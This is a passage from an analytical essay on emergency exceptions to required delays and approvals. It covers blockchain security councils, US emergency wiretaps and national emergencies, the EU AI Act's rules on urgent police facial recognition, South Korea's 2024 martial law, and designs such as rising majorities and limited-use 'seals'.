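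In the version Buterin describes, a disagreement between proof systems opens the emergency path, and the council may only choose between their two results. A rollup with a single proof system can also use this kind of trigger. Polygon zkEVM, for example, enters an emergency mode if someone submits two different valid proofs for the same batches of transactions.

Suppose two proof systems each have a 1 percent chance of accepting a false result, and the council picks the wrong answer 3.8 percent of the time, the failure rate from Buterin's estimate for an eight-member council. Exactly one system fails about 2 percent of the time, so the council lets a false result through in about 0.075 percent of cases. Both systems fail together in another 0.01 percent. The total is below 0.09 percent, compared with 1 percent for a single system with no council. If one bug in ten affects both systems, the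 total roughly doubles.

Such bugs are plausible because different teams have to implement the same difficult operations. The ZKsync bug of August 2025 was in ecPairing, an operation that Ethereum programs use in cryptography. Scroll Security Council's *Scroll Mainnet Emergency Upgrade on 2026-02-23* (2026) describes a missing check in the same operation at Scroll, another rollup. The two bugs were separate, and Scroll's would have blocked results from becoming final instead of letting a false one through. But they suggest that independently written proof systems are likely to have bugs in similar places.

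### What a disagreement cannot reveal

None of the published reports on the ZKsync and Arbitrum emergencies describes two contradictory results on the live chain, so a trigger that requires such a contradiction would probably not have fired in any of those emergencies.

Sometimes there is no second answer to compare. In August 2025 Scroll's prover stopped producing proofs for some valid transactions and withdrawals slowed, according to Scroll Security Council's *[Security Council Report] Scroll Mainnet Emergency Upgrade on 2025-08-08* (2025). ZKsync had the same type of emergency in May 2025. A protocol could add a timer that opens the emergency path after several days without a final result, but a rollup's operator could then open the path whenever it liked by withholding proofs.

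A flaw that nobody has exploited produces no contradiction to set off a strict trigger. In April 2025 the company Axiom reported a bug that would have let Scroll's operators pass off false results as valid, and the council repaired it before any false result appeared. Under a strict trigger, the repair would have been public for 30 days before taking effect. Someone could set off the trigger by deliberately submitting a false proof, but that would reveal the flaw to everyone, so the repair would have to be ready beforehand.

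Many faults lie outside the proof system. Scroll Security Council's *Scroll Mainnet Emergency Upgrade on 2025-04-25* (2025) also covers a flaw in a bridge contract that could have let an attacker create tokens from nothing. Arbitrum's timelock flaw was in its governance contracts. When a thief moves stolen ether, every proof system correctly accepts the transaction as valid, so a council bound by a Stage 2 rule could not have frozen the KelpDAO money. Some people would consider that an advantage, because the council could not freeze anyone else's money either.

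L2BEAT warns that its stages measure how far a rollup depends on trusted people, and that a team can easily deploy very unsafe software that qualifies for Stage 2. A measured trigger makes the emergency path harder to abuse but does not help with faults it cannot detect.

### Setting off a trigger on purpose

An attacker can deliberately create the condition that triggers an emergency exception. In 2022 a thief borrowed enough voting power to pass an emergency proposal at the Beanstalk protocol, whose fast path required a large majority of votes. Similarly, where a protocol turns to its council when two proof systems disagree, someone who finds a flaw in either system can make them disagree whenever they choose. If the council can only choose between the two answers, the attacker still has to fool or corrupt it to steal anything. But each disagreement could delay withdrawals until the council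 decides, which may be enough for an attacker who has a grudge or has bet against the token.

A rollup's own developers are best placed to abuse the trigger. Under L2BEAT's rules, a fault detected on the chain removes the 30 days' notice that users would otherwise get. A developer who hid a flaw in one proof system could trigger it later and include unrelated changes in the urgent repair. Buterin's version prevents most of this abuse, because the council chooses between two answers without changing any code. The repair could then go through the ordinary 30 days while the council settled any disagreements that arose.

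## Acting first and seeking ratification

The Arbitrum council seized the ether stolen from KelpDAO, then let token holders decide who should receive it. A ratification rule requires anyone who acts first to submit to such a decision.

A rule that allows acting first and seeking ratification lets the actor begin on its own judgement, and a second body then decides whether to approve within a set time after the actor begins. If that body refuses, the rule sets the consequence, such as stopping at once or destroying whatever the actor gained.

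If the rule doesn't state what happens when the second body refuses to ratify, that body can only express an opinion. Drafters also have to settle what happens if it never answers, and whether a refusal could come too late to undo the action.

### When acting first does less harm

The earlier formula can be extended to compare ratification with asking for approval first. Assume the second body always judges correctly. If the actor asks first, the only harm is the share of L that builds up before the answer, aL, and only when the emergency is real. If the actor begins first, the only harm is the share of H that a refusal comes too late to prevent or undo, rH, and only when the emergency is false. Beginning first is better when:

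p > rH / (rH + aL)

H is still 900 and L is still 100. A kidnapper about to board a train will be gone before any judge replies, so a is 1. If police can delete nearly everything they collect while searching for him, r might be 0.05. The threshold is then 45/145, or about 0.31, so even a fair suspicion justifies starting the search.

If a refusal cannot undo any of the damage, r is 1 and the threshold returns to 0.9, as if there were no second body. If the loss builds evenly over a week and a judge could answer in two hours, a is about 0.012 and the threshold is 0.97, so the actor should nearly always ask first. Ratification therefore suits cases where an answer would come too late and a refusal could still repair most of the damage.

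### Emergency wiretaps in the United States

Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, the US government normally needs an order from a special court before it can tap a suspected spy's communications. Getting the order takes time and a judge may refuse it, so the requirement works much like a mandated delay.

Under the statute, as republished on the website CustomsMobile, the Attorney General can authorize a tap without an order in an emergency. The Attorney General must reasonably determine that surveillance will be needed before the government can "with due diligence" obtain an order, and that the facts would justify one. The Attorney General must also inform a judge at the time, personally or through a deputy, and then has seven days to apply for the order.

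The government uses the notice to inform the judge, not to ask permission. This puts the starting time on record with someone outside the Justice Department, so the government cannot later change when the clock started.

Unless a judge issues an order, the wiretap must end when agents get the information they wanted, when the judge refuses the order, or after seven days, whichever comes first.

The limits on using the results are much the same as those for pen registers, devices that record which numbers a phone contacts. PolicyRisk's *Authorization During Emergencies* summarizes the pen-register rules. If a judge denies an order or never issues one, the government cannot use the information in court or before other official bodies. It also cannot use or share information about a US person in any other way without that person's consent, unless the information shows a threat of death or serious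 bodily harm and the Attorney General approves.

These limits apply whenever there is no order, even if the government never asked for one, so it gains nothing by letting the week pass. The wider bar on use protects only US persons, so a refusal restricts the government less when the target is not a US person. Agents also still know what they heard during the surveillance, whatever limits apply to its use.

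Congress has also extended the government's deadline to apply, from the original 24 hours to 72 hours in late 2001 and seven days in 2008. The usual argument for more time is that a full application takes days to prepare. A shorter first filing, with the full application to follow, would have met that need without letting every emergency tap run for up to a week before the government files anything.

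Emergency authorizations rose after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Attorney General John Ashcroft told the Senate in March 2003 that he had signed more than 170, over three times as many as in the law's first 23 years. Both the threat and the deadline had changed by then, so the increase does not show that the longer deadline encouraged false emergencies.

A count of refusals would be more informative, but even a very low count would be ambiguous. The judges might be approving whatever the government had already done, or the Attorney General might be authorizing only taps that were sure to win approval. The second explanation has some support. In 2006 Attorney General Alberto Gonzales argued that the emergency path was slower than critics supposed, because he had to be satisfied that the court's standard was met before he let a tap begin. He was defending a program under which the National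 Security Agency had monitored some international calls since 2001 without going to the court at all. A strict ratification rule can make officials more careful before they act, but it does not constrain actions they never submit for approval.

### Live facial recognition under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies a ratification rule to police use of "real-time remote biometric identification", which compares the faces of people passing through a public place with a database. The Act bans police from using it except to find certain victims or missing persons, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in serious crimes. Even for these purposes, a country must first pass its own law allowing it.

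Article 5(3) of the Act requires police to get authorization for each use from a court or an independent authority, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). In an urgent case, police may start without authorization but must request it within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete all the data and results.

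Police can skip some steps in an emergency, but they must still have completed an assessment of the system's impact on fundamental rights. They can prepare most of it long beforehand, which leaves less to do at the time.

The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* treat a case as urgent only if getting authorization first is "effectively and objectively impossible". Under the guidelines, the 24 hours run from the start of use, generally when police have switched on the cameras and the system makes its first comparison, and the system's logs can show whether the request was on time. The approving body must also be independent of the force using the system. The guidelines cite a ruling by the EU's top court that a public prosecutor who had taken part in an investigation was not neutral enough to authorize access to data for it.

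Police must also delete any database they built specially for the search, but they may keep one they hold lawfully for other purposes. If they challenge the refusal, a trustee can hold the data until a final decision, and police should not normally have access to it in the meantime.

Article 5(3) leaves two gaps. It sets a deadline for police to request authorisation but none for the court to decide, and police have to stop the search only if the court refuses. Unless national law sets a deadline for the court, an unapproved search could therefore finish before the court rules. The Act also requires the court to check whether the search was necessary, proportionate and limited, but not whether it was urgent. Police must explain why they did not ask earlier, but the Act does not state that a poor explanation is enough for a refusal.

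These rules have applied since February 2, 2025. The amendment of July 2026 added new bans to Article 5 but did not change paragraph 3 (Council of the EU, 2026). There is little experience with the rules so far. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found in early 2026 that no regulator had announced any action over the Act's banned practices. Better evidence should follow, because police must notify two authorities of each use, and according to the European Commission's *Recital 36*, those authorities should report to the Commission every year. Under the guidelines, the reports should cover the number of authorizations and their results.

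### High-risk systems under Article 46

Article 46 of the same Act has a looser version of the rule. Suppliers of a "high-risk" AI system, a category that includes many law enforcement tools, must normally show that it meets the Act's requirements before anyone uses it. Police or civil protection authorities facing an exceptional threat to public security or an imminent threat to life may put a system into service without this assessment or prior permission, but they must request authorization "during or after the use without undue delay". If the national market surveillance authority refuses, they must stop using the system at once and discard the results.

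Article 46 has no equivalent of the 24-hour limit, and it too sets no deadline for the authority's answer. If the authority approves, it informs the European Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within 15 days, the law deems the authorization justified. One public body has examined the case by then, so treating silence as consent is more defensible than it would be for the first decision. But the authority may leave sensitive details of police operations out of the notice, so the other countries may have little basis for an objection.

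The 2026 amendment did not postpone Section 5 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, so Article 46, which is in that section, has applied since August 2, 2026. The sections that define high-risk systems and set their requirements do not apply until December 2, 2027 for uses such as law enforcement, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Public authorities that already use such systems when the rules start have until August 2, 2030 to comply. For now, there is almost nothing for Article 46 to exempt systems from. The authority may also approve a system only if it meets the high-risk requirements, which do not yet bind anyone.

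### What silence means

The rules so far give different answers to the same question. South Korea's rule on martial law differs from all of them.

| Rule | Who begins? | Time limit for asking | If nobody answers | If the second body refuses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US emergency wiretap | Attorney General | 7 days | The tap ends after 7 days | The tap ends, with limits on using the results |
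| AI Act, Article 5(3) | Police | 24 hours | The Act does not say | Police stop and delete the data |
| AI Act, Article 46 | Police or civil protection | "Without undue delay" | The Act does not say | They stop and discard the results |
| South Korean martial law | President | President must notify parliament without delay | Martial law continues | President must lift it |

If the second body sometimes fails to answer for reasons nobody controls, the best default is to apply the original formula to only the harms still to come, so the action should continue only if p exceeds H/(H + L). For most emergency powers over other people, H is large, so the action should lapse.

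But the actor can often influence whether the second body answers. If the action lapses without an answer, the actor has a reason to file its papers and help the body meet, but if it continues, the actor gains from delay, missing documents or absent members. Most proposals to reform US emergency law would make the action lapse. Several bills would end a national emergency after 30 days unless Congress approved it, and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman would require a larger majority at each renewal.

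If emergency measures lapse unless ratified, opponents can end a justified emergency by staying away from the vote. An invading army could do the same by preventing parliament from meeting, so Germany's Basic Law provides for a small committee that can act in parliament's place.

### South Korea, December 3 to 4, 2024

South Korea's constitution lets the president declare martial law alone, after the cabinet has deliberated. The National Assembly can then demand its end by a majority vote of all 300 members, and the president must comply. This is strictly a veto rather than ratification, because martial law can continue without the Assembly's approval.

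President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television at about 10:30 p.m. on December 3. Shortly beforehand, he had called 11 cabinet members to his office, but he called nine others too late or not at all. *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Kim, 2026) reports that several of those 11, including the prime minister, testified that Yoon had told them his decision without inviting discussion.

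At 11 p.m. a military decree took effect that banned political activity, including the Assembly's. Police closed off the parliament building, and around midnight special forces landed by helicopter. Legislators climbed the fence or pushed through the cordon. Staff piled furniture against the doors, and soldiers broke windows to get in.

At about 1 a.m., some two and a half hours after the declaration, all 190 members who had reached the chamber voted to end martial law, including 18 from Yoon's party. Soldiers began to leave the building, but Yoon did not announce that he would lift martial law until about 4:30 a.m., when the cabinet approved the decision.

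The Assembly needed 151 votes to lift martial law, so if soldiers had kept out 40 more members, martial law would have remained legally in force, however many legislators opposed it. Blocking the doors made sense for Yoon because martial law continued unless the Assembly voted to end it. If it had instead expired after, say, 12 hours without approval, preventing a vote would have ended it. To keep it in force, Yoon would have needed 151 votes in favor from an Assembly where his party held 108 seats.

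A president willing to send soldiers into parliament might also ignore a lapse. But the rule would still help soldiers and officials decide whether an order is lawful, because they can tell that a deadline has passed without waiting for news of a vote. Whatever the default, the second body has to be able to meet, which requires a ban on obstructing its members and a way for them to vote from elsewhere if the building is closed.

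The courts took much longer to rule. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, four months after he declared martial law, finding that the declaration had lacked legal grounds and that he had not followed the required procedures. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence, partly for denying cabinet members their right to deliberate and for falsifying the proclamation to hide this. A lower court had sentenced him to life in prison for insurrection in February 2026, and prosecutors have asked for the death penalty on appeal. The Seoul High Court will rule on that appeal on January 26, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026).

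In another case, an appeals court on December 4, 2026 reduced Yoon's prison sentence from 30 years to 23 for sending drones over Pyongyang around October 2024. The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) reports that the flights were meant to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law. Had North Korea retaliated, the Assembly might have faced a real military crisis when it voted, and rejecting martial law would have been much harder.

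### Is approval after the event a formality?

The main objection to ratification is that the second body reviews the action only after it has been taken. Even if that body is impartial and competent, harm that has already occurred is no longer a reason to stop.

Suppose an emergency has a 60 percent chance of being real. Acting does 900 units of harm (H) if the emergency is false, and not acting does 100 (L) if it is real. A second body asked in advance should refuse, because acting is justified only if the chance is above 90 percent. Now suppose the body hears the case after 800 of the 900 units of harm have already happened and can't be reversed. Stopping would prevent only 100 units of harm if the emergency is false and would cause 100 if it is real. The threshold for continuing is now 50 percent, so the body should approve an action it would have refused in advance. An actor who knows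 this has a reason to do the most harmful part first.

Refusing also makes the second body responsible for whatever happens next, and a missed emergency is the more visible mistake.

A second body can refuse quickly, as South Korea's Assembly did, but the conditions there were unusually favorable. The opposition controlled the Assembly, and the decree threatened the members' own power. A judge reviewing one wiretap has much less at stake and hears only from the government.

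Rules can counter the objection by judging whether the actor was justified in starting, given what it knew then, separately from whether it should continue. The AI Act comes close to this, because the court applies the same test to an urgent search as it would have applied beforehand. Deleting the data also gives a refusal some effect after the search is over, when an order to stop would achieve nothing. The actor risks losing what it gained, so it has a reason to start only searches that it can defend.

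### What a refusal can still undo

Some actions, such as a curfew or a freeze on transfers, do harm only while they last. A second body that meets within hours can prevent most of that harm, so a short deadline for ratification matters more than any remedy afterwards.

Officials can seal or delete much of the data that surveillance collects, but they cannot reverse what people have already done with it. The AI Act therefore forbids any decision that harms someone legally if it rests solely on the system's output. An arrest needs other evidence too, so a mistaken match that a court later rejects is less likely to have led to someone's detention.

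Other actions cannot be undone. Nobody can recall a missile after its buyer has fired it, or make a published secret private again. For these actions, r is close to 1, and ratification protects people little better than a review months later. If an outside body can answer in time, the actor should ask first.

Drafters can sometimes split such an action into a step that cannot wait and one that can. Arbitrum's council did this with the stolen ether. Police could record a crowd immediately and leave the images with a trustee until a court allowed them to search the images for a face. That would preserve the evidence if the court took two days to answer, but it would not stop a kidnapper from leaving in the meantime.

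## Expiry, renewal and limits on use

Under a ratification rule, a second body decides within hours or days of the start whether to approve the use of emergency authority. A sunset allows much more time, because the holder can use the authority until the set date without asking anyone. Nobody has to undo what the holder did before that date.

An expiry date has little effect if renewal is easy, as when a president can renew each year by signing a notice. Renewal is harder if it needs a legislative vote, because the president must then persuade enough legislators to reach the required majority, and some of them may dislike the policy. Some rules also require new reasons at each renewal, which helps only if someone other than the president can reject them.

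### The National Emergencies Act

In the early 1970s, US Senator Charles Mathias discovered that an emergency declared in 1950, during the Korean War, was still in force and that the government was relying on it to fight in Vietnam. His discovery led to the National Emergencies Act of 1976, according to *Statement of Elizabeth Goitein* (2024). Goitein studies emergency powers at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute.

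When the president declares a national emergency under the Act, special powers in more than 130 other statutory provisions become available. The president must name the powers and report to Congress every six months on spending. The emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Congress also gave itself the power to end an emergency at any time by concurrent resolution, and required itself to meet every six months to consider doing so.

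The Supreme Court's ruling in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) took away this power, along with Congress's easy way of blocking arms sales. The House had overruled an official's decision to let an immigrant, Jagdish Chadha, stay in the country. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president. In 1985 Congress replaced the concurrent resolution in the Act with a joint resolution. It made the same change for arms sales.

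If everyone votes, ending an emergency against the president's wishes now takes 290 representatives and 67 senators, up from 218 and 51. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency President Trump declared to pay for a border wall, but The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* notes that they lacked the votes to override his veto.

Congress also neglected the six-monthly reviews for more than 40 years, as Goitein told senators at a hearing (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Restoring Congressional Oversight Over Emergency Powers*, 2024). She said expiry, which was supposed to be the default, had become "the rare exception".

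The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) shows how rarely national emergencies expire. Presidents declared 33 between November 1979 and September 14, 2001. Nine were still in force in June 2026. Presidents had ended 22 by order, at least four of them while declaring a new emergency on the same subject. The status of one is unclear because no president seems to have renewed or ended it. The only one that simply expired protected Russian assets connected with a uranium deal. It lapsed in 2013, a year after President Obama had declared a replacement covering the same property.

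One emergency, concerning Iranian oil, technically lapsed for two months in early 2018 because the president renewed it late, but the Brennan Center still lists it as in force. Presidents do end emergencies they no longer want, but they could do so without an expiry date, and almost no emergency has ended because its expiry date passed.

### The emergencies of 2026

The Brennan Center counted 51 active emergencies by November 5, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026). There were 43 in May 2024. The White House declared one of the newest in August, in *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026).

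The oldest emergency, concerning Iran, dates from the hostage crisis of 1979. President Trump renewed it on November 3, 2026, for its 48th year. In the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026), he wrote that relations with Iran "have not yet normalized" and that the January 1981 agreements, which ended the hostage crisis, were still being carried out. He did not mention that the United States had been at war with Iran that spring. The Act did not require him to give reasons, only to publish a notice that the emergency would continue and send it to Congress.

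*Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* (Zhang, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the president renewed the emergency that followed the September 11 attacks. He renewed the drug trafficking emergency around the start of December. According to EconoTimes' *White House Extends Global Illicit Drug Trafficking Emergency One Year* (2026), overdose deaths had fallen by 14 percent and fentanyl deaths by 22 percent. A falling toll can still be very high, so this doesn't show that the renewal was wrong. But nobody had to consider whether it was justified before the emergency continued.

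Most of these 51 emergencies exist to support sanctions, so the situation is less dramatic than it sounds. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets the president freeze property and forbid transactions with foreigners, but only after declaring an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat". Of the first 33 emergencies on the Brennan Center's list, 31 involved this law. If the emergency lapses, the sanctions lose their legal basis, so presidents renew it for as long as they want the sanctions.

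The required declaration has therefore become somewhat formulaic. In 2015 President Obama declared an emergency over Venezuela. The Miller Center's *The Evolution and Limits of Friction in Presidentially Declared Emergencies* quotes a senior aide explaining that the United States "does not believe that Venezuela poses some threat to our national security".

Emergencies declared outside IEEPA are a better sign of how presidents use exceptional powers at home. In *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, Goitein (2025) counts only five such emergencies before 2019, all in response to sudden events such as Hurricane Katrina. The border wall emergency, declared in 2019, did not respond to a sudden event.

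Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, published in April on the legal site Lawfare, found a much sharper break in Trump's second term. In one year he issued roughly as many emergency orders outside IEEPA as any predecessor had in a whole presidency. At that pace, he would issue six and a half times as many as in the average presidential term this century. Even excluding the burst of orders in his first month, he was on course to exceed the combined total of Obama, Biden and his own first term.

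These figures come from a search for the words "emergency" and "emergencies" in executive orders and proclamations. Diamond considers the total an underestimate because the search misses federal agencies' use of emergency powers on the president's instructions, National Guard deployments, and deportations under the Alien Enemies Act. But the search may catch orders that mention an emergency without using any special power, and one emergency can produce several orders. The projection assumes that the first year's pace will continue. Diamond's employer, which supplied the data, develops legal arguments on executive power, and he wants courts to review emergencies more strictly.

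A New York Times analysis carried in The Spokesman-Review found that presidents declared about seven emergencies per four-year term from 1981 to January 2025. That count includes sanctions and excludes follow-up orders, so it isn't comparable to Diamond's.

Diamond's main example is the national energy emergency, which Trump declared on his first day back in office in January 2025, citing insufficient energy production. Agencies have used it to keep coal plants open and to shorten environmental reviews. Over the same period the administration tried to block wind power, and its hostility to renewable energy contributed to the cancellation of at least 26.5 gigawatts of new wind capacity in 2025. In January 2026 the president extended the emergency for another year without further explanation. Supporters could argue that the shortage is of dependable supply, and that coal is more reliable than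 wind. If renewal had required new reasons, and someone had the power to reject them, the president would have had to make that argument.

### Requiring Congress to renew

Bills in both houses, the ARTICLE ONE Act and the REPUBLIC Act, would have reversed the default by ending an emergency after 30 days unless Congress approved it. An approved emergency would have lasted up to a year before both houses had to vote again. Expedited procedures would have prevented congressional leaders from blocking a vote.

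Committees in both houses approved these bills in 2024, and the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee did so unanimously, according to JURIST's *The Art of Nonviolent Reform* (2025). Neither became law. Diamond expects that President Trump would veto any bill of this kind.

The 30-day expiry in these bills would matter far more than the current one-year expiry. A president can now preserve an emergency with the support of 34 senators, but under the bills would need about half the Senate and half the House. Presidents would still be free to act in the first month, when speed matters most.

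The bills would also apply to existing emergencies, except those that rely only on IEEPA, according to the Niskanen Center, a think tank that supports the bills. That exemption probably covers most of the 51. Goitein favors handling sanctions in a separate law, partly because requiring approval would not fix their other problems, such as the lack of due process for Americans whose assets the government freezes. She also suggests that Congress could vote on sanctions programs as a package. Separate votes on 51 emergencies would mean about two a week across the two houses. A package would save time, but a member who objected to one program could oppose it only by voting against all of them.

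The Brennan Center repeated the 30-day recommendation in an October 2026 report. Ilya Somin, a law professor at George Mason University who places himself well to the right of the Brennan Center, endorsed the recommendation in *New Brennan Center Report on Curbing Executive Power* (2026). In *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (2026), published on Just Security on November 20, he argued for tighter limits, some of which he developed with Joshua Braver of the University of Wisconsin.

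Under the proposals EconoTimes summarizes, a declaration under the National Emergencies Act would last only 10 to 14 days, depending on whether Congress is in session, and Congress would have to pass new legislation to continue it. Measures under IEEPA would end after 30 or 60 days unless Congress extended them. Presidents could impose sanctions only on authoritarian states, and courts could examine whether an "unusual and extraordinary threat" exists. Somin also wants tighter rules for sending troops into American cities. He and Braver argue in a forthcoming book chapter that reform needs both legislation and "strong, nondeferential judicial review"; the chapter's abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026).

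Ten to 14 days is enough for Congress to act when most members agree. In September 2001 it authorized military force three days after the attacks. The short limit is riskier for sanctions, which often work slowly, because a foreign government may hold out if it expects them to lapse in two months.

Legislatures can also come to renew emergencies routinely. Israel has been in a state of emergency since its founding in 1948, and its parliament, the Knesset, has to keep extending it. Johnson's *Permanent Emergency* explains that some of the country's legal rules apply only during an emergency, so they would lapse if it ended. Members who think the emergency is over therefore still have a reason to vote to extend it. The legislature could avoid this by moving the rules it wants to keep into ordinary law, one at a time.

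### Ackerman's rising majorities

In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), written with terrorist attacks in mind, Bruce Ackerman proposed that the executive act alone only until the legislature could meet and decide, which meant one week if it was in session and at most two if it was not. A simple majority could then continue the emergency for about two months. To keep renewal from becoming routine, each later two-month extension would need a larger majority than the last.

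| Stage | Share required | Votes needed in the House | Votes needed in the Senate | Senators who can end it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First one or two weeks | None | None | None | None |
| Next two months | Majority | 218 | 51 | 50 |
| Next two months | 60% | 261 | 60 | 41 |
| Next two months | 70% | 305 | 70 | 31 |
| Every two months after that | 80% | 348 | 80 | 21 |

The table applies his shares to a US Congress in which everyone votes. After a little over six months, 21 senators could end the emergency, whereas today 67 would have to oppose the president. A president who expected this would have a reason to plan from the start for the emergency to end, and to keep the opposition informed.

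Under South Africa's constitution, a state of emergency lasts 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for up to three months at a time. The first extension needs a majority of all members, and each later one needs 60 percent.

The most obvious objection is that a small minority could end emergency powers during a real emergency, or demand favors for letting them continue. Ackerman's defenders can answer that a majority could still pass ordinary laws to deal with the problem, and that six months is enough time to write them. This answer is good for a pandemic, when legislators can debate each measure, but weaker for an invasion that keeps the legislature from working normally.

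The same freedom to pass ordinary laws also offers a way around the rule. After the terrorist attacks of November 2015, France declared a state of emergency for 12 days, and Parliament kept renewing it until 2017. Just before it expired, Parliament wrote several of the emergency powers into permanent law, including the power to restrict people's movements without a warrant and to close places of worship, as Johnson describes. Requiring a rising majority would have made the renewals harder, but Parliament could still have passed the permanent law with an ordinary majority.

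The French votes also show how much can depend on whether a rule counts votes cast or all members. In February 2016 the National Assembly extended the emergency by 212 votes to 31. That was 87 percent of the votes cast, enough even for Ackerman's last stage, but only 37 percent of the chamber's 577 members. If the rule had counted all members, the government would have had to bring many more of them to the chamber. In July 2016, days after a truck attack killed 86 people in Nice, the vote was 489 to 26, with 85 percent of all members in favor. Frightened legislators can meet a very high threshold, which is reasonable if the danger is new but a problem if they are reacting mainly to fear.

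A strict procedure for one kind of emergency also gives governments a reason to use a different law. During the Covid-19 pandemic, South Africa declared a "state of disaster" instead of a state of emergency. It did so under an ordinary statute that let a minister extend the declaration month by month, and the government kept it in place for just over two years. India and Argentina also chose another route when they relied on decrees.

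Ackerman's rule would also need to stop a president who loses a vote from declaring the same emergency again under a new name. US presidents have replaced one emergency with another on the same subject several times, though not to escape a vote.

Ackerman would have let the government use the emergency to detain people without evidence against each of them. The legal scholar David Cole argued in *The Priority of Morality* (2004) that this is wrong for any length of time, so no renewal rule would answer his objection.

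### A fixed number of uses

A rule can instead limit how many times the holder may use the exception. RPIP-60 is a proposal of this type for Rocket Pool, an Ethereum service that pools users' ether to earn rewards for helping to run the network. Protocol upgrades would normally wait three weeks between approval and execution. The security council could shorten the wait to three days, but doing so would use up a "seal", and the council would start with only one.

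The council could use a seal to speed up an upgrade only if token holders had specifically asked for a fast upgrade, at least 75 percent of the vote had supported it, and the council considered it safe. Users would still get three days' notice. Token holders could restore a seal by vote, even as part of the same upgrade that used it. They could also set the number of seals to zero if, for example, the council had a conflict of interest over a coming change. The council would separately have an unlimited power to veto harmful upgrades, but would have to publish its reasons.

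The published text of RPIP-60 dates from March 2024 and is labeled "draft", so it illustrates a design but doesn't show how well it works. A vote followed by a three-day wait would be far too slow to stop a theft. This process suits a bug that is already public, like Compound's in 2021, where the vote for the first proposed fix would have passed the 75 percent threshold.

A budget of uses can restrain an actor even when nobody reviews its decisions. In the earlier model, an actor that faces no penalty always skips the delay. Suppose again that it loses 100 (L) by waiting through a real emergency and gains 10 (B) whenever it skips the delay. Now give it a single use, and let V be what it expects to gain by saving that use for later. Using it now is worth B − V and waiting is worth −pL, so the actor skips the delay only when:

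p > (V − B) / L

The actor needs to be at least 50 percent sure of the emergency if V is 60, and at least 90 percent sure if V is 100. The 90 percent threshold is right when a false emergency does 900 units of harm to others.

But V measures what a future use is worth to the actor, even if that use is unjustified. A president with one waiver a year might save it for a favored ally and delay a more urgent sale. If unused waivers also expired at the end of the year, V would fall to zero on the last day, and the president would have no reason to hold back. RPIP-60 avoids this problem because its seals do not expire, and only a vote can replace one.

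A small allowance of emergency uses can also run out during a real emergency. Two of the ZKsync council's five emergency repairs in 2026, on February 5 and August 15, came less than two weeks after the one before. If the council had held a single use, and token holders had needed about two weeks to restore it, the time a routine change takes there, it would have had no use left for either repair. With two uses, it could have made all five on time.

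### Limits on time and limits on number

Some emergency powers do harm for as long as they are in force. If a curfew does 10 units of harm a day, a 30-day limit caps the total at 300 units and a 14-day limit caps it at 140. Allowing only one curfew would not cap the harm, because that curfew could continue indefinitely.

Other powers do all their harm in a single act. If each needless arms sale does 900 units of harm, a president with a 14-day emergency could approve ten sales and do 9,000. Shortening the emergency to seven days would make little difference, since approving a sale takes only a signature. A limit of one sale per emergency would cap the harm at 900.

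One declaration can open both powers whose effects end with the emergency and powers whose effects outlast it. An order under the US energy emergency that keeps a coal plant running has little effect once the order ends, but a mine opened after a shortened environmental review remains. President Biden ended the border emergency on his first day in January 2021, but the sections of wall built with emergency funds stayed up. Neither a 30-day limit nor Ackerman's rising majorities can reverse what the government builds or sells before the first vote.

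The holder of an emergency power can get around a limit on the number of uses by doing more with each one. Under RPIP-60, one fast upgrade could contain any number of changes if 75 percent of voters agreed. The Foreign Assistance Act prevents this by capping the dollar value of the president's arms-sale waiver. Software can enforce a similar cap on emergency actions that move money, but it cannot easily measure how much a code change matters.

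## Review and penalties after the event

Software can count how often a council uses its fast path, but a person has to judge whether a particular use was necessary. After-the-fact review restrains the actor subject to the delay only if that actor expects someone to examine the decision and punish a bad one.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer cannot find that someone misused an emergency exception unless the rule defines an emergency. The inspectors who examined the 2019 arms sales had no definition to apply, so they could check little more than the paperwork.

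The reviewer also needs a record made before anyone knew the outcome. This makes it harder for the actor to pick reasons afterward that fit what happened. It also helps the reviewer judge the decision fairly, since a precaution looks foolish when the feared attack never comes, even if the warning was credible.

The reviewer must not depend on the actor or share its interests. Arbitrum's council reports on its own emergencies, and President Trump removed the Inspector General during the arms-sale investigation. A finding of misuse must also have consequences, such as a fine, a dismissal or the reversal of the action.

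Weaknesses in these conditions multiply. Suppose actors leave a usable record 70 percent of the time, an independent reviewer examines 70 percent of the recorded cases, the definition is clear enough to expose 70 percent of the false claims examined, and 70 percent of those findings lead to a sanction. The chance that a false claim leads to a sanction is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 percent. To produce the expected penalty of 1,000 from the earlier example, the sanction would have to be about 4,200. If any of the four figures is zero, the expected penalty is zero regardless of the size of the sanction.

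### Why judges seldom ask whether the emergency exists

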